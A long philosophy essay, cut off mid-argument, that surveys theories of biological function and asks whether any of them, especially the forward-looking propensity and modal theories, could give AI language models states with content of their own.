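# Counterfactual and forward-looking theories of function, and whether they could ground intentionality in AI systems

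## What has a thing's function to do with what its states are about?

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief is about rain or a map is about a coastline. (Despite the name, it has no special connection with intending to do things.) Teleosemantic theories explain intentionality in terms of functions. Roughly, they hold that a state inside a creature is about rain because its function is to carry information about rain, or to guide behaviour that suits rain. Most proponents think a thing's functions come from its history, above all from natural selection. A smaller group thinks they come from what the thing is disposed to do, or from what it would contribute by doing it. The choice affects which things can have states that are about anything. AI systems are among the doubtful cases, because they did not evolve and leave no offspring.

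### Being about something, and getting it wrong

Suppose a woman wakes in the dark, hears drops hitting the window and comes to believe that it is raining. Her belief is about the weather, and its content, or what it represents, is that it is raining. The content determines what would make the belief correct or incorrect. If the drops come from a neighbour's sprinkler and it is not raining, her belief misrepresents the world. It is false because it is still a belief about rain, whereas a belief that something wet was hitting the glass would have been true.

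Many philosophers regard this capacity for error as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). The entry also distinguishes two things that a theory ought to explain: why a state has any content at all, and why it has that particular content.

The woman might leave a note on the kitchen table saying that it is raining. The ink marks are about rain too, but only because she and her family understand them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, since the marks get their content from the people who write, read or use them. If mental states also got their content from further mental states that interpreted them, the explanation would never end, as the British philosopher David Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*. Some states must therefore have original intentionality, which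 is content they possess in their own right. Papineau looks for its source in biological function, and thinks the many philosophers who have looked for it in consciousness are mistaken.

That ambition limits which functions teleosemanticists can use to explain content. A laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor, but it may well have that function only because an engineer intended it to. An intention is itself a state with content, so a theory of original intentionality that relied on such functions would be circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Teleosemanticists therefore need functions that do not depend on anybody's having a purpose in mind.

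### Why a cause is not enough

An obvious first idea is that the woman's belief is about rain because rain causes beliefs like it. Effects do carry information about their causes: smoke carries information about fire, and a wet pavement about recent rain. The American philosopher Fred Dretske called this relation indication and gave it a strict definition. A state of type R indicates a condition C when C in fact holds and, against suitable background conditions,

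P(C | R) = 1,

that is, when the probability of C, given R, is one. It follows at once that nothing can indicate what is not so. If the woman's state occurs on a dry night, it has not indicated rain falsely. It has not indicated rain at all.

A cruder causal theory, on which a state represents whatever always causes states of its type, has the same problem. The sprinkler has just caused one of the woman's rain beliefs, so what always causes them is not rain but, at most, rain or a sprinkler. The content of the belief then becomes "it is raining or a sprinkler is on", and the belief is true. Each apparent mistake adds its own cause to the content and so stops being a mistake. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem. A defender of the theory could count only causes in good conditions, but it is hard to say what makes conditions good without saying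 that they are the ones in which the belief is true.

Functions can help explain error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Tugby's *Teleology* gives the example of a knife, which is for cutting even if it never cuts anything. A damaged pineal gland that releases no melatonin (the hormone that helps to regulate sleep) still has the function of releasing it, and biologists call its failure a malfunction. For this reason, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If the state in the woman's head has the function of indicating rain, and tonight it occurs without rain, it has failed to perform its function, so the theory can account for her error.

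Papineau locates the relevant function of a state in what it makes its possessor do, and gives less weight to what triggers it. His example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other monkeys respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. Papineau imagines that passing clouds and aeroplanes trigger most of the eagle calls. Looking up would still help the monkeys only when there is an eagle, so the call would be about eagles and most of the calls would be false. The high failure rate doesn't count against the function, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

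Functions supply a modest standard of correctness, one that doesn't imply that a pineal gland has any obligation to do its job. Teleosemanticists take it to be a plain fact that the gland has a certain function, and when it fails to perform that function, they take that to be a plain fact too. They hope to explain truth and falsity in terms of facts like these.

### Two standard theories of function

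We therefore need to know what functions are. A function is what a thing or part is for, as opposed to everything else it does, and a theory of function has to distinguish the two. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood. It also regularly makes a thudding noise, which is useful to doctors but is only a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three things that philosophers usually ask of such a theory: it should show how functions explain something, separate functions from accidental usefulness (noses hold up glasses), and leave room for malfunction.

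On the etiological theory, a thing's history determines its function. In Larry Wright's 1973 account, the best-known early version, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump, not because they thud. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander then tied the idea to natural selection. In Neander's 1991 definition, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped an organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led selection to favour the genes for the organ. The theory easily accounts for malfunction, because a heart attack does not change the history of hearts. Its drawback is that new things have no functions. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, imagine a bacterium with a fresh mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium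 survive from the first day, but on the etiological theory it has no function until selection has had time to act. Defenders of the theory have widened "selection" to include other processes, such as learning within a single life, and the training of an AI system is another candidate.

The causal-role theory comes from a 1975 paper by Robert Cummins. It defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. By pumping, the heart contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, much as pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. The part's history is irrelevant, because the aim is to explain how the system works, not why the part exists. But on this theory a heart with a hole in it that cannot move enough blood does not malfunction; it simply lacks the function, and Cummins accepted that. The theory also counts a great many effects as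 functions. Neurons give off heat as well as signals, and Dong and Piccinini complain that both qualify. Even a tumour's contribution to a patient's death can qualify, if the investigator wants to explain the death. The inability to account for malfunction is the more serious problem for a theory of content. If a state that fails to indicate rain thereby lacks the function of indicating rain, then the woman has made no mistake, which was also the problem with appealing to causes alone.

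### Contributed, contributes, will contribute, would contribute

There are many other theories, and the verb tense each uses to define function is a fairly good guide to how they differ. The heart can serve as an example for all of them.

| The verb | Theory | Why pumping is the heart's function |
|---|---|---|
| contributed | Etiological | Pumping by earlier hearts contributed to survival and reproduction, and so hearts spread |
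| contributes | Causal-role | Pumping contributes to something the body can do now |
| will probably contribute | Propensity | The power to pump gives the animal a propensity to survive in its natural habitat |
| would contribute | Modal | If this heart pumped, its pumping would contribute to the animal's fitness |

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter put forward the propensity theory in 1987, and Bence Nanay the modal theory in 2010. Dong and Piccinini favour an account that defines function mainly by what a thing contributes now, but the contribution must be regular and serve a biological goal such as survival or reproduction. Under these requirements, producing heat is not a function of neurons, and what tumours do is not a function either.

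In a healthy animal with a long ancestry, all four verbs are true of the heart, so a physiologist seldom has to choose among them. In unusual cases, only some of them apply. The bacterium's mutation has not contributed in the past, but it contributes now and is likely to keep doing so. A heart that has just stopped contributes nothing and may never contribute again, although its pumping would help a great deal. Papineau, who calls the non-historical theories "forward-looking", allows that they may pick out useful biological categories, but he insists that only past effects can explain why an organ is there, since a future benefit cannot have produced it.

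### Swampman

The oddest and most famous of these cases is Swampman, which the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's matter rearranges itself into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

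Davidson still held that there was a difference. In his view, Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and could mean nothing by the word "house", because he had not learned it through encounters with houses. Davidson thought Swampman could acquire the missing history in time, and that being artificial does not in itself create this handicap. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984. As she explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996), Davidson was concerned with the missing years of learning, while she was more concerned with the missing evolution.

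If Swampman were in the bedroom with the sprinkler outside, he would hear the drops, mutter something about the weather and go to find an umbrella. On the etiological theory, his heart does not have the function of pumping, because it has no history of selection, and for the same reason nothing in his brain has the function of indicating rain. His states therefore have no content, and he cannot even be mistaken about the rain. Many people find this very hard to accept of a creature who would pass every test that Davidson would pass. It is even harder to accept if conscious experience depends only on the present state of the brain, because Swampman can then have a sensation of red. It will presumably seem to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present brain, and Neander and Papineau have denied that experience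 must have content. Swampman is much less of a problem for non-historical theories, because his heart keeps him alive as well as Davidson's would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts avoiding the Swampman problem among the main attractions of Nanay's account.

In 1996 Millikan, Neander and Papineau all replied that a scientific theory need not fit the intuition. People once had the intuition that whales are fish, and biologists were right to overrule it. Someone in 1700 might easily have imagined water that was not H2O, but that would not have shown that such water was possible. Neander had also proposed an explanation for why the intuition is so strong. In nature, anything so intricately organised has come from selection or design, so people habitually infer a function from the look of design, and this habit misleads them in an invented case where the look is accidental.

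Millikan adds that the kinds science studies are "real kinds", groups whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that a scientist can study a few and learn about the rest. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about other frogs because frogs inherit their genes from common ancestors and selection keeps weeding out departures. Swampman resembles other people only because he happens to resemble Davidson. He therefore falls outside the kind that human psychology studies, and she argues that his supposed thoughts do too.

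Papineau later took a softer line, maintaining in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* that the case is "not even the start of an objection". He understands teleosemantics as a claim about what representation turns out to be in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. He can therefore grant that an imaginary Swampman might well have thoughts, but he accepts that teleosemantics would be false if a real one turned up. His defence thus requires that every actual system that guides its behaviour by representations has a history of selection. Peters (2014) challenges this requirement in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, with an argument similar to Davidson's that uses only real organisms.

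The replies show that a strong intuition about a fantastic creature cannot refute the etiological theory by itself, but they do less to show that history is needed. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025) imagines Davidson going to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, with neither team knowing which man it has. Both teams study how their subject remembers, finds his way about and tells one thing from another, and they explain these abilities by what his inner states represent. It is hard to see where the second team's explanations would fail. If they would not fail, then explanations of this sort do not depend on a history of selection. Millikan's point about kinds does not answer this argument, because the argument concerns what the explanations need, whether or not Swampman belongs to the same kind as other people.

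Millikan's second argument is aimed at anyone who would replace history with present dispositions, and it does not depend on kinds. On such a view, Swampman's rabbit thoughts are about rabbits because he is disposed to respond to rabbits with them. But he would respond the same way to a good mechanical rabbit at a theme park, and at a magicians' convention he might respond that way to almost anything. Those circumstances have to be ruled out, and the natural way is to say that they are not normal. For human beings, what counts as normal would depend on the past of the species and of the individual, but Swampman has neither. Millikan concludes that only history can settle what a thought refers to. She admits that she is partly shifting the burden of proof by challenging her opponents to supply another principle for ruling those circumstances out. The challenge is still fair, and a forward-looking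 or counterfactual theory of content has to meet it.

### A language model in outline

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a less fanciful case that raises these questions. When it prints a sentence about rain, the sentence has at least derived intentionality, because readers understand it, but it is unclear whether anything inside the model has content of its own. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations that together predict how a piece of text will continue. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Its activations are the temporary patterns of numbers that arise while it processes a particular input, and they are the closest counterpart to whatever went on in the woman's head when she heard the drops. In pre-training, engineers run the network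 over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the word or word fragment that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning adjusts them further with more selective material, such as model answers, people's ratings of the network's replies or problems with checkable solutions, until the network follows instructions and holds a conversation. After training, developers ordinarily leave the weights fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next, whether a user wants a weather report summarised or a computer program repaired.

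## Is a function a propensity to help its bearer survive?

Whether any of those activations has a function depends on which theory of function is right. Philosophers developed the forward-looking theories with animals in mind, and the best known is the propensity theory. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) arrive at it in *Functions* through a puzzle about time.

### An effect that may never happen

Teeth are for pulping food, but the animal may die before its next meal. Most bees never sting anything, but their stings still have a function. So a statement about function seems to describe a present thing by referring to a future event that may never happen. Even if the event does happen, it comes too late to explain why the thing is the way it is. Earlier causes made the bee's sting what it is, and the sting would have been the same if nothing had ever disturbed the bee.

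One response is to deny that there are functions in nature and say that we use the word to pick out effects that interest us. A kidney would then have one function for an anatomist and another for a chef. Bigelow and Pargetter object that people are also interested in rainbows, but no physicist thinks that mist is for making them. Another response appeals to a plan in somebody's mind, which exists before the thing and can help cause it. This works for a nutcracker, but less well for a tool whose maker copied the shape of older tools without realising that it gives balance, and not at all for teeth, unless God designed them. As with the trackpad, a theory of content that relied on such plans would also be circular.

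The etiological theory needs no plans, and Bigelow and Pargetter treat it as their main rival. They object that it stops functions from explaining survival. Suppose a biologist says that stings have persisted because they have the function of driving off intruders. On the etiological theory, to have that function is to have persisted because of driving off intruders. The biologist would then be saying that stings have persisted for that reason because they have persisted for that reason.

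Bigelow and Pargetter compare this with an old objection to Darwin, that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase because the fittest are, by definition, whichever creatures survive. The usual answer is that fitness is a disposition, not a record of success. Sandra Mitchell (1995) points out in *Function, Fitness and Disposition* that identical twins in the same surroundings are equally fit, even if one happens to die before breeding. Fragility is also a disposition. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard, because its molecular structure means it would probably break if someone dropped it. Its fragility can therefore help explain a later breakage. Bigelow and Pargetter propose that functions are dispositions too.

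The charge of circularity only requires an etiological theorist to stop using the word "function" to explain why a trait persisted. The theorist can still say that stings persisted because earlier stings drove off intruders, which is informative and not circular.

### The definition

Bigelow and Pargetter reach their definition by asking what a history of selection must be like to give a trait a function. Sweating, for example, must have cooled animals when they were hot, and it must have helped them fairly often. It must also have helped for a reason, because traits that last for generations by luck, or because they come bundled with a useful trait, should not be credited with functions. A trait that meets these conditions gave its bearers a standing propensity to survive, which dependably improved their chances. But the first animals to sweat already had that propensity. Bigelow and Pargetter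 conclude that sweating had its function from the start, and that the later record of success merely reflects it. A trait has a biological function, they write, "just when it confers a survival-enhancing propensity on a creature that possesses it".

We can write this as a comparison of probabilities. A trait T has the function of producing an effect E when

P(S | T produces E, in H) > P(S | T does not produce E, in H),

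where S is the creature's survival over some period and H is its natural habitat. The two sides compare creatures that are otherwise alike. Without that condition, a useless trait could pass the test merely because healthier animals tend to have it. The probabilities are propensities, so a count of how many animals actually survived is good evidence for them but does not settle them, since a small population can have a run of bad luck.

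Imagine a species of vole with a reflex that keeps it still whenever a shadow passes overhead, which makes it hard for hawks to spot. On an island with hawks, a vole with a working reflex has a 0.55 chance of surviving the year, and an otherwise identical vole that never keeps still has a 0.40 chance. The difference is +0.15, so the reflex has the function of keeping the vole still. Then the hawks die out. Both sorts of vole now survive more often, but stopping for every gull's shadow leaves less time to feed. The chances become 0.68 for a vole that keeps still and 0.70 for one that doesn't, a difference of −0.02. The vole's body and behaviour are unchanged, but as soon as the island without hawks counts as its natural habitat, the reflex has no function.

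Bigelow and Pargetter say that after a sudden change in a creature's surroundings, people go on treating the old surroundings as its natural habitat for a while, then eventually switch to the new ones. They admit that the moment of switching is vague and that the idea of a natural habitat is unclear for domestic animals, but they think many useful scientific concepts are vague in the same way.

The vagueness can nevertheless decide whether there is a function at all. Suppose that hawks visit the island only in some years. If the natural habitat has hawks in two years out of ten, the reflex changes a vole's average yearly chance of survival by

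0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.02 = +0.014,

and so it has a function. If there are hawks in one year out of ten, the figure is

0.1 × 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.02 = −0.003,

and it has none. A biologist would have to decide how long a stretch of years to average over, and the definition offers no guidance.

Organs have natural habitats too. A heart's natural habitat is a body whose other organs work as they do in healthy members of the species. A healthy heart may not improve the survival chances of a patient dying of liver failure, but it still has its function, because it would improve them if the liver were working. Bigelow and Pargetter apply the same idea to a cell within an organ. They also apply it to larger systems, so that a microscopic organism can have a function in a pond, and the pond in a forest.

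This makes functions subjunctive, meaning that they depend on what would happen. A laboratory-born vole's reflex has a function even if the vole never sees the island. When a creature does survive, the function helps explain why, just as fragility helps explain a breakage, by pointing to some structure in the creature that made survival more likely.

Bigelow and Pargetter acknowledge that the definition leaves open what "enhancing" survival requires. It might mean raising the chance of survival significantly above what it would be without the trait, or lifting it over some threshold. On the original island, the vole's reflex raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.55, which passes both tests if the threshold is 0.5. If a harsh climate lowered those figures to 0.30 and 0.45, the reflex would add just as much but fail the threshold test. The threshold version thus has the odd result that a trait can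 lose its function because life has become harder in some unrelated way.

Finally, Bigelow and Pargetter want one theory to cover both organs and tools. They suggest that a thing has a function when one of its effects gives it a propensity to be selected, whether by nature, as with organs, or by people, as with nutcrackers. A nutcracker's function depends on what people have in mind when they choose it, regardless of what its inventor intended, so a nutcracker that cooks reliably choose for cracking crab claws has that function too. The suggestion would extend to anything that people keep for what it does, including AI models. But functions of this kind depend on people's intentions, so they cannot explain original intentionality.

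### Where the two theories disagree

The propensity theory and the etiological theory assign the same functions to most organs, but they differ in four cases that Bigelow and Pargetter discuss.

| Case | Propensity theory | Etiological theory |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful trait on its first appearance | It has a function at once | It has none until selection has acted |
| A trait that no longer helps in the natural habitat | It has no function | It keeps the function it evolved for |
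| A world like ours that began by chance five minutes ago | Hearts, teeth and stings have functions | Nothing has a function |
| The sound of the heartbeat, which alerts doctors to disease | It has the function of alerting them | It has no such function |

A new trait is the propensity theory's best case. It may die out through bad luck, but if it spreads, that is because of what it does, and Bigelow and Pargetter find it natural to say that it had a function from the beginning. They concede that when a trait has stopped helping, people sometimes say that its function is to do something that is now harmful, but they think it would be more accurate to say that this was its function. If the change is recent, their theory also implies that the trait still has its function, because its natural habitat is still the old one, where it would help.

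Every creature in the five-minute-old world is in the position of Davidson's Swampman. Their hearts pump just as ours do, and Bigelow and Pargetter think it absurd that none of them should be for pumping. Millikan replies to such cases in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that an accidental heart has only the outward marks of purpose, as fool's gold has only the outward marks of gold. Mitchell finds this reply unsatisfying because it assumes the point at issue. She instead compares two real species of butterfly, the Monarch and the Viceroy, which have nearly the same bright colouring. On the traditional account, which she follows, birds learn to avoid Monarchs because they taste foul, and avoid Viceroys only because they mistake them for Monarchs. (David Ritland and Lincoln Brower found in 1991 that birds dislike the taste of Viceroys too, but a mimic that did taste good would serve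 her argument just as well.) Mitchell argues that the Monarch's colours have the function of warning and the Viceroy's the function of deceiving, and that we can tell the difference only from their histories.

Doubles of this sort are less of a problem for the propensity theory than she supposes. If the foul-tasting species disappeared, birds would learn that butterflies with those colours are good to eat, and the colours would soon stop protecting a tasty mimic. The foul-tasting species, however, would be just as safe without the mimic. The two patterns therefore improve survival under different conditions, which a biologist could discover by experiment without knowing how either pattern evolved.

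A more serious problem comes from the theory's appeal to natural habitats. Garson (2019), in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, imagines the Arctic ice melting quickly. Bigelow and Pargetter would say that the ice is still the polar bear's natural habitat for a time, so its thick fur still has a function. Garson suspects that this can be true only because polar bears have recently lived and thrived on the ice. But in a world five minutes old, no species has recently thrived anywhere. If natural habitats depend on the past, that world has no natural habitats and hence no functions. Bigelow and Pargetter objected to the etiological theory because it has this same consequence. They could instead define a creature's natural habitat as wherever it is now, but then the bear's fur would lose its function as soon as the ice melted. The theory can still give a function to a new mutation,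 because the species that carries it has a past and therefore a natural habitat.

Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that this difficulty applies to dispositions in general. To say what something is disposed to do, one has to specify the conditions. If these are the actual conditions, the thing can gain or lose the disposition whenever they change. If they are standard conditions, it is hard to say what makes them standard without mentioning selection or design.

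Paul Griffiths, a later defender of a forward-looking view, doubts that a "natural" habitat has to be a historical one. *In what sense does 'nothing make sense except in the light of evolution'?* (Griffiths 2009) points out that biologists study invasive species, such as the cane toad in Australia, in places where they did not evolve, and can say without much trouble how their parts help them survive there. Griffiths agrees that a lion on the savannah is more instructive than a lion in a cage, but he thinks this is because mechanisms are more interesting to study where they work well, and because their performance in the old habitat is better evidence about how they evolved. This explains well how biologists choose what to study, but it is less help to Bigelow and Pargetter, who need the habitat to settle what a part's function is. If the right habitat is whichever one researchers find most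 instructive, functions will depend on people's interests after all, as they did for the anatomist and the chef.

### The heartbeat, and two senses of "trait"

Doctors now use the sound of the heart to diagnose disease, and this saves lives. On the definition as it stands, alerting doctors is therefore a function of the sound. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that this "sounds wrong". They think it sounds wrong because the sound is an automatic by-product of pumping, not because it lacks the right history, since plenty of other traits seem to have functions without that history. The sound helps the patient to survive, but this does not help the sound to persist, because everyone's heart would make a noise whether or not doctors listened. They suggest that a more careful version of the theory might exclude such automatic contributions, but they do not supply one.

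The reply depends on what "its own survival" means. Suppose a doctor hears a patient's heart murmur and repairs a valve in time. That heart beats for another twenty years because of the sound it made, so in this patient the sound has contributed to its own survival. The heartbeat as a kind, found in people generally, would have existed anyway. Bigelow and Pargetter define functions by what a trait does for the creature that has it, but they deal with the heartbeat by considering whether the kind would persist. Peter Godfrey-Smith, who bases functions on selection in the recent past, objected in 1994 that the theory switches in this way between single traits and kinds of trait. The distinction matters because a kind persists through many generations of bearers, and an account of why it persists begins to look like the etiological theory applied to the future.

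The same distinction helps with an objection that Mitchell first made in 1993. She thinks functions are supposed to explain why a trait is there, and that propensities cannot. In many primates, males are larger than females. Darwin thought that larger males had won more contests for mates, and a later hypothesis was that the sexes had come to eat different foods. Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey compared species in 1977 and found the size difference in polygamous ones, where males compete fiercely, which supported Darwin. Mitchell says that on the etiological theory, identifying the function of large size explains why male primates are large, whereas on the propensity theory it explains only why a large male has more offspring than a small one.

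Bigelow and Pargetter have a partial answer, which Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, finds in their discussion of new traits. Today's males may be large because large size had the function of winning contests in their ancestors, and selection passed it on. The function of one male's own size cannot explain why he is large, but on the etiological theory nothing his size does now can explain that either. Mitchell herself concludes that the two theories explain different things and need not compete. For a theory of content this objection is fairly mild, because someone can ask what a vole's inner state is about without asking how voles came to have such states.

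### More than survival

Taken literally, the definition gives the wrong answer about much of biology, because it mentions only survival. Adult mayflies have mouthparts that never develop fully. The males of *Antechinus*, a small Australian marsupial, have a frenzied mating season, after which their immune systems collapse and they all die. Neither trait helps the animal survive, but both make sense as ways of leaving more offspring. Griffiths therefore replaces survival with survival and reproduction, as the best current theory of evolution understands them. In the formula above, S would be replaced by something like the expected number of descendants.

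What counts as a function then depends partly on how well biologists understand evolution. Conservationists in New Zealand gave extra food to the kakapo, a rare flightless parrot, and too many of the chicks were male. This seemed like bad luck until they considered a hypothesis from the 1970s that well-fed mothers can gain more descendants by investing in sons. If so, the birds' bodies were adjusting the sex ratio in response to the food.

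Griffiths also argues against putting history first. To find out what oddly shaped sperm were selected for, a biologist has to work out how they helped the males that produced them long ago. If this requires knowing what the sperm had already been selected for, the biologist has to go back to still earlier males, and so on without end. If it does not, the biologist can also work out what sperm do for living males without knowing their history. This is a strong argument about the order of investigation, but an etiological theorist can accept it and still hold that the contribution becomes a function only after selection has acted on it.

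Two newer proposals try to give propensities a firmer physical basis. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, treats fitness as a present capacity that changes from moment to moment, falling when food is scarce and reaching zero at death. Van Hateren also conjectures that every organism contains an internal process that roughly estimates the organism's fitness and makes its behaviour more variable when the estimate is low. An animal that is doing badly would then try more things at random until something worked. Van Hateren's simulations suggest that such a process could evolve, but no direct evidence supports the conjecture.

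In *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023), García-Valdecasas and Deacon think that appealing to propensities makes it clear only in hindsight what makes a disposition beneficial. They define function as the work that an organism does, at each moment, to reproduce and to counter its constant tendency to break down. For example, a mammal's metabolism replaces the heat that escapes from its skin, and a physiologist can measure both the heat lost and the heat produced. García-Valdecasas and Deacon compare this work to velocity, which a moving object has at an instant even though it covers no distance in that instant. If this account succeeds, there is no need to wait and see whether a trait proves beneficial. But a heart that has stopped does no work, and it is one of the things that a theory of function most needs to describe.

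### The heart that can no longer pump

The propensity theory allows a trait to keep its function in some cases where it fails. A bee that misses its target still has a sting that improves its chances, and a vole that freezes in front of a hawk that has already seen it still has a useful reflex. Even a heart that a drug has temporarily stopped can keep its function. Hundertmark gives the example of a sugar cube wrapped in cling film, which remains soluble in water because the film only masks the disposition to dissolve. A drug might likewise mask a heart's power to pump.

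If disease has destroyed the muscle, however, there is no power left to mask. The heart no longer gives the patient any propensity to survive, so by the definition it has no function and therefore cannot malfunction. Millikan gives the example of a defective can opener, which will not open a can however hard one forces it, but is still for opening cans. Even a heart that pumps only a third of the normal amount keeps the patient alive, so by the definition it has its function and is performing it. Comparing pumping with not pumping provides no standard by which a third is too little.

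The natural fix is to judge a damaged heart by what hearts of its kind do, but this requires some way to classify it as a heart even though it cannot pump. The etiological theory classifies it by its ancestry, and a propensity theorist who does the same is again relying on history. *Proper functions* (2022) argues that dispositional theories in general either cannot account for malfunction or can do so only by multiplying functions.

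In the 1970s, Christopher Boorse had offered an ahistorical standard, defining a part's function by its contribution to a goal. In this tradition, a thing can have a goal without having a mind. A homing missile has its target as a goal because it corrects its course when knocked aside, and living things make similar adjustments that keep them alive and help them reproduce. A part's physiological function is whatever it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in members of the species of the same age and sex. A diseased state is one that reduces the part's ability to make this contribution below the typical level. Boorse can say what is wrong with both the ruined heart and the weak one, because most people's hearts do better. Bigelow and Pargetter rejected this reliance on what is typical, because frequencies can differ from propensities.

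Neander pointed out in 1991 that if a disease damaged nearly everyone's heart, the damage would become typical, and on Boorse's definition nobody would be ill. As Garson reports, Boorse responded in 2002 by measuring what is typical over a longer period, more than "a lifetime or two" and perhaps thousands of years. The diseased hearts are then few compared with all the healthy hearts of the past. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the definition depend on the past. *Probabilistic Foundations of Teleology and Content* openly accepts a similar dependence, since it defines functions by comparing probabilities and the fitness of ancestors in the past, while leaving out selection itself.

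Denis Walsh's relational theory, from 1996, holds that a trait has a function only relative to a selective regime, a particular set of conditions that affect fitness. Its function is the way it contributes to fitness under those conditions. The vole's reflex has a function relative to the island with hawks and none relative to the island without them. A past regime gives the trait a historical function, and the present regime gives it a current function. An individual vole whose reflex is broken malfunctions relative to any regime in which that kind of reflex contributes to fitness. The theory does not need to choose one habitat as the natural one. This is an advantage in biology, where researchers can state which conditions they mean, but it is more awkward for a theory of content. The state that makes the vole keep still would presumably be about hawks relative to one island and about nothing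 relative to the other, even though the vole would be in the same state on both.

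## Is a function what an effect would contribute if it occurred?

Anyone who calls the ruined heart defective has already classified it as a heart. In *A Modal Theory of Function*, Bence Nanay (2010) thinks this step causes trouble for every standard theory of function. He concludes that an organ's function must depend on that one organ, and on what would happen if it did various things. It cannot depend on other organs of the same kind, as the etiological theory says it does.

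### What makes a heart a heart?

Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the human heart, from its tokens, the individual hearts. On the etiological theory, a token gets its function from what earlier tokens did. Nanay similarly reads the propensity theory as a theory about what hearts in general are likely to contribute. Walsh's relational theory refers to the average fitness of individuals with a certain type of trait. All these theories need a way to decide which things are hearts.

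Hearts are usually defined as the organs with the function of pumping blood. Neander herself had written in 1991 that "most biological categories are only definable in functional terms". But a theory of function can't use this definition, because it would explain why an organ has the function by saying that it is a heart, and explain why it is a heart by saying that it has the function.

Sorting organs by shape, size and colour doesn't work either. A fish's heart looks little like a person's, and a badly malformed human heart may look like neither. Sorting them by what they actually do also fails, because a heart that cannot pump doesn't do what other hearts do.

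The remaining option is to sort traits into types by descent. Biologists call two traits homologous when both descend from the same trait in a common ancestor. An eagle's wings are homologous with the forelegs of an ancient amphibian, so a type based on descent alone would contain both, and the eagle's wings would have the function of crawling. A biologist could include only recent relatives, but it is hard to say how recent. The eagle's eyes are also homologous with the amphibian's, and they do seem to belong to a single type. The only difference Nanay can find is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but came to favour forelimbs for something new. What counts as recent therefore depends on what the trait was selected for. On the etiological theory, what a trait was selected for is its function, so the definition is circular again.

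Neander and Alex Rosenberg (2012), in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions*, reply that the etiological theory can start from lineages instead of types. A woman's heart belongs to a line of organs that runs back through her mother's heart and her grandmother's. Along some stretch of that line, natural selection favoured the organs because they pumped. This fact about selection settles both what the organs in that stretch are for and that they belong to one type, so neither depends on the other. The line of forelimbs from the amphibian to the eagle divides into types where selection for crawling gave way to selection for flying.

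In *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* (2012), Nanay argues that nobody can trace such a line without first identifying the relevant organ in the mother as a heart. Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, shows how to trace it without doing so. The daughter's heart grew by a process that she inherited from her parents, and a biologist can describe the genes, cells and chemical signals involved without mentioning what the heart is for. The process never changes beyond recognition in one generation. Belonging to the same lineage is also transitive, so if A shares a lineage with B, and B with C, then A shares one with C. Many small steps can therefore connect organs millions of years apart, even very different ones. The tiny bones of the mammalian ear, for example, can be traced back through the jawbones of early four-legged animals to the gill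 arches of jawless fish. A malformed heart belongs to its lineage because the usual inherited process produced it, even if that process went badly.

This answers the charge of circularity. *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory* (Leahy and Huber 2017) defends the etiological theory along similar lines, using an account of how traits lose their functions.

Osamu Kiritani's defence is less complete. In *Function and Modality* (2011), Kiritani points out that on the etiological theory, too, a function can differ from what actually happens. A heart that has stopped ought to be pumping, and "ought" is a modal word just as "would" is. That is true, but it doesn't help identify hearts. Kiritani's more useful suggestion uses the example of sea turtles, which dig nests with their flippers. The digging contributes to their reproduction whether or not flippers evolved for it,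 so it is a function in Cummins's causal-role sense and doesn't presuppose an etiological function. An etiological theorist can therefore use such contributions to sort ancestral organs into types, and then use the types to define etiological functions. Kiritani repeats in a second note, *Modality and Function* (2011), that nothing forbids this. The suggestion removes the circle, but only descent can connect a malformed heart with the ancestral hearts that pumped, so it needs lineages as much as Neander and Rosenberg do.

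Nanay's argument therefore does not refute the etiological theory. His own theory may still be better, particularly for failed organs and creatures with no ancestors.

### The definition

On Nanay's theory, a stopped heart has the function of pumping because pumping would contribute to the fitness of the person whose heart it is. The theory therefore allows for malfunction even though a heart's function depends on that heart alone. If the function depended on what the heart actually does, a stopped heart would not have the function of pumping, so its failure to pump would not be a malfunction.

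By fitness he means inclusive fitness, which covers an organism's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of its relatives. He prefers this to survival partly because many other things may intervene between a trait's action and the organism's later survival or death.

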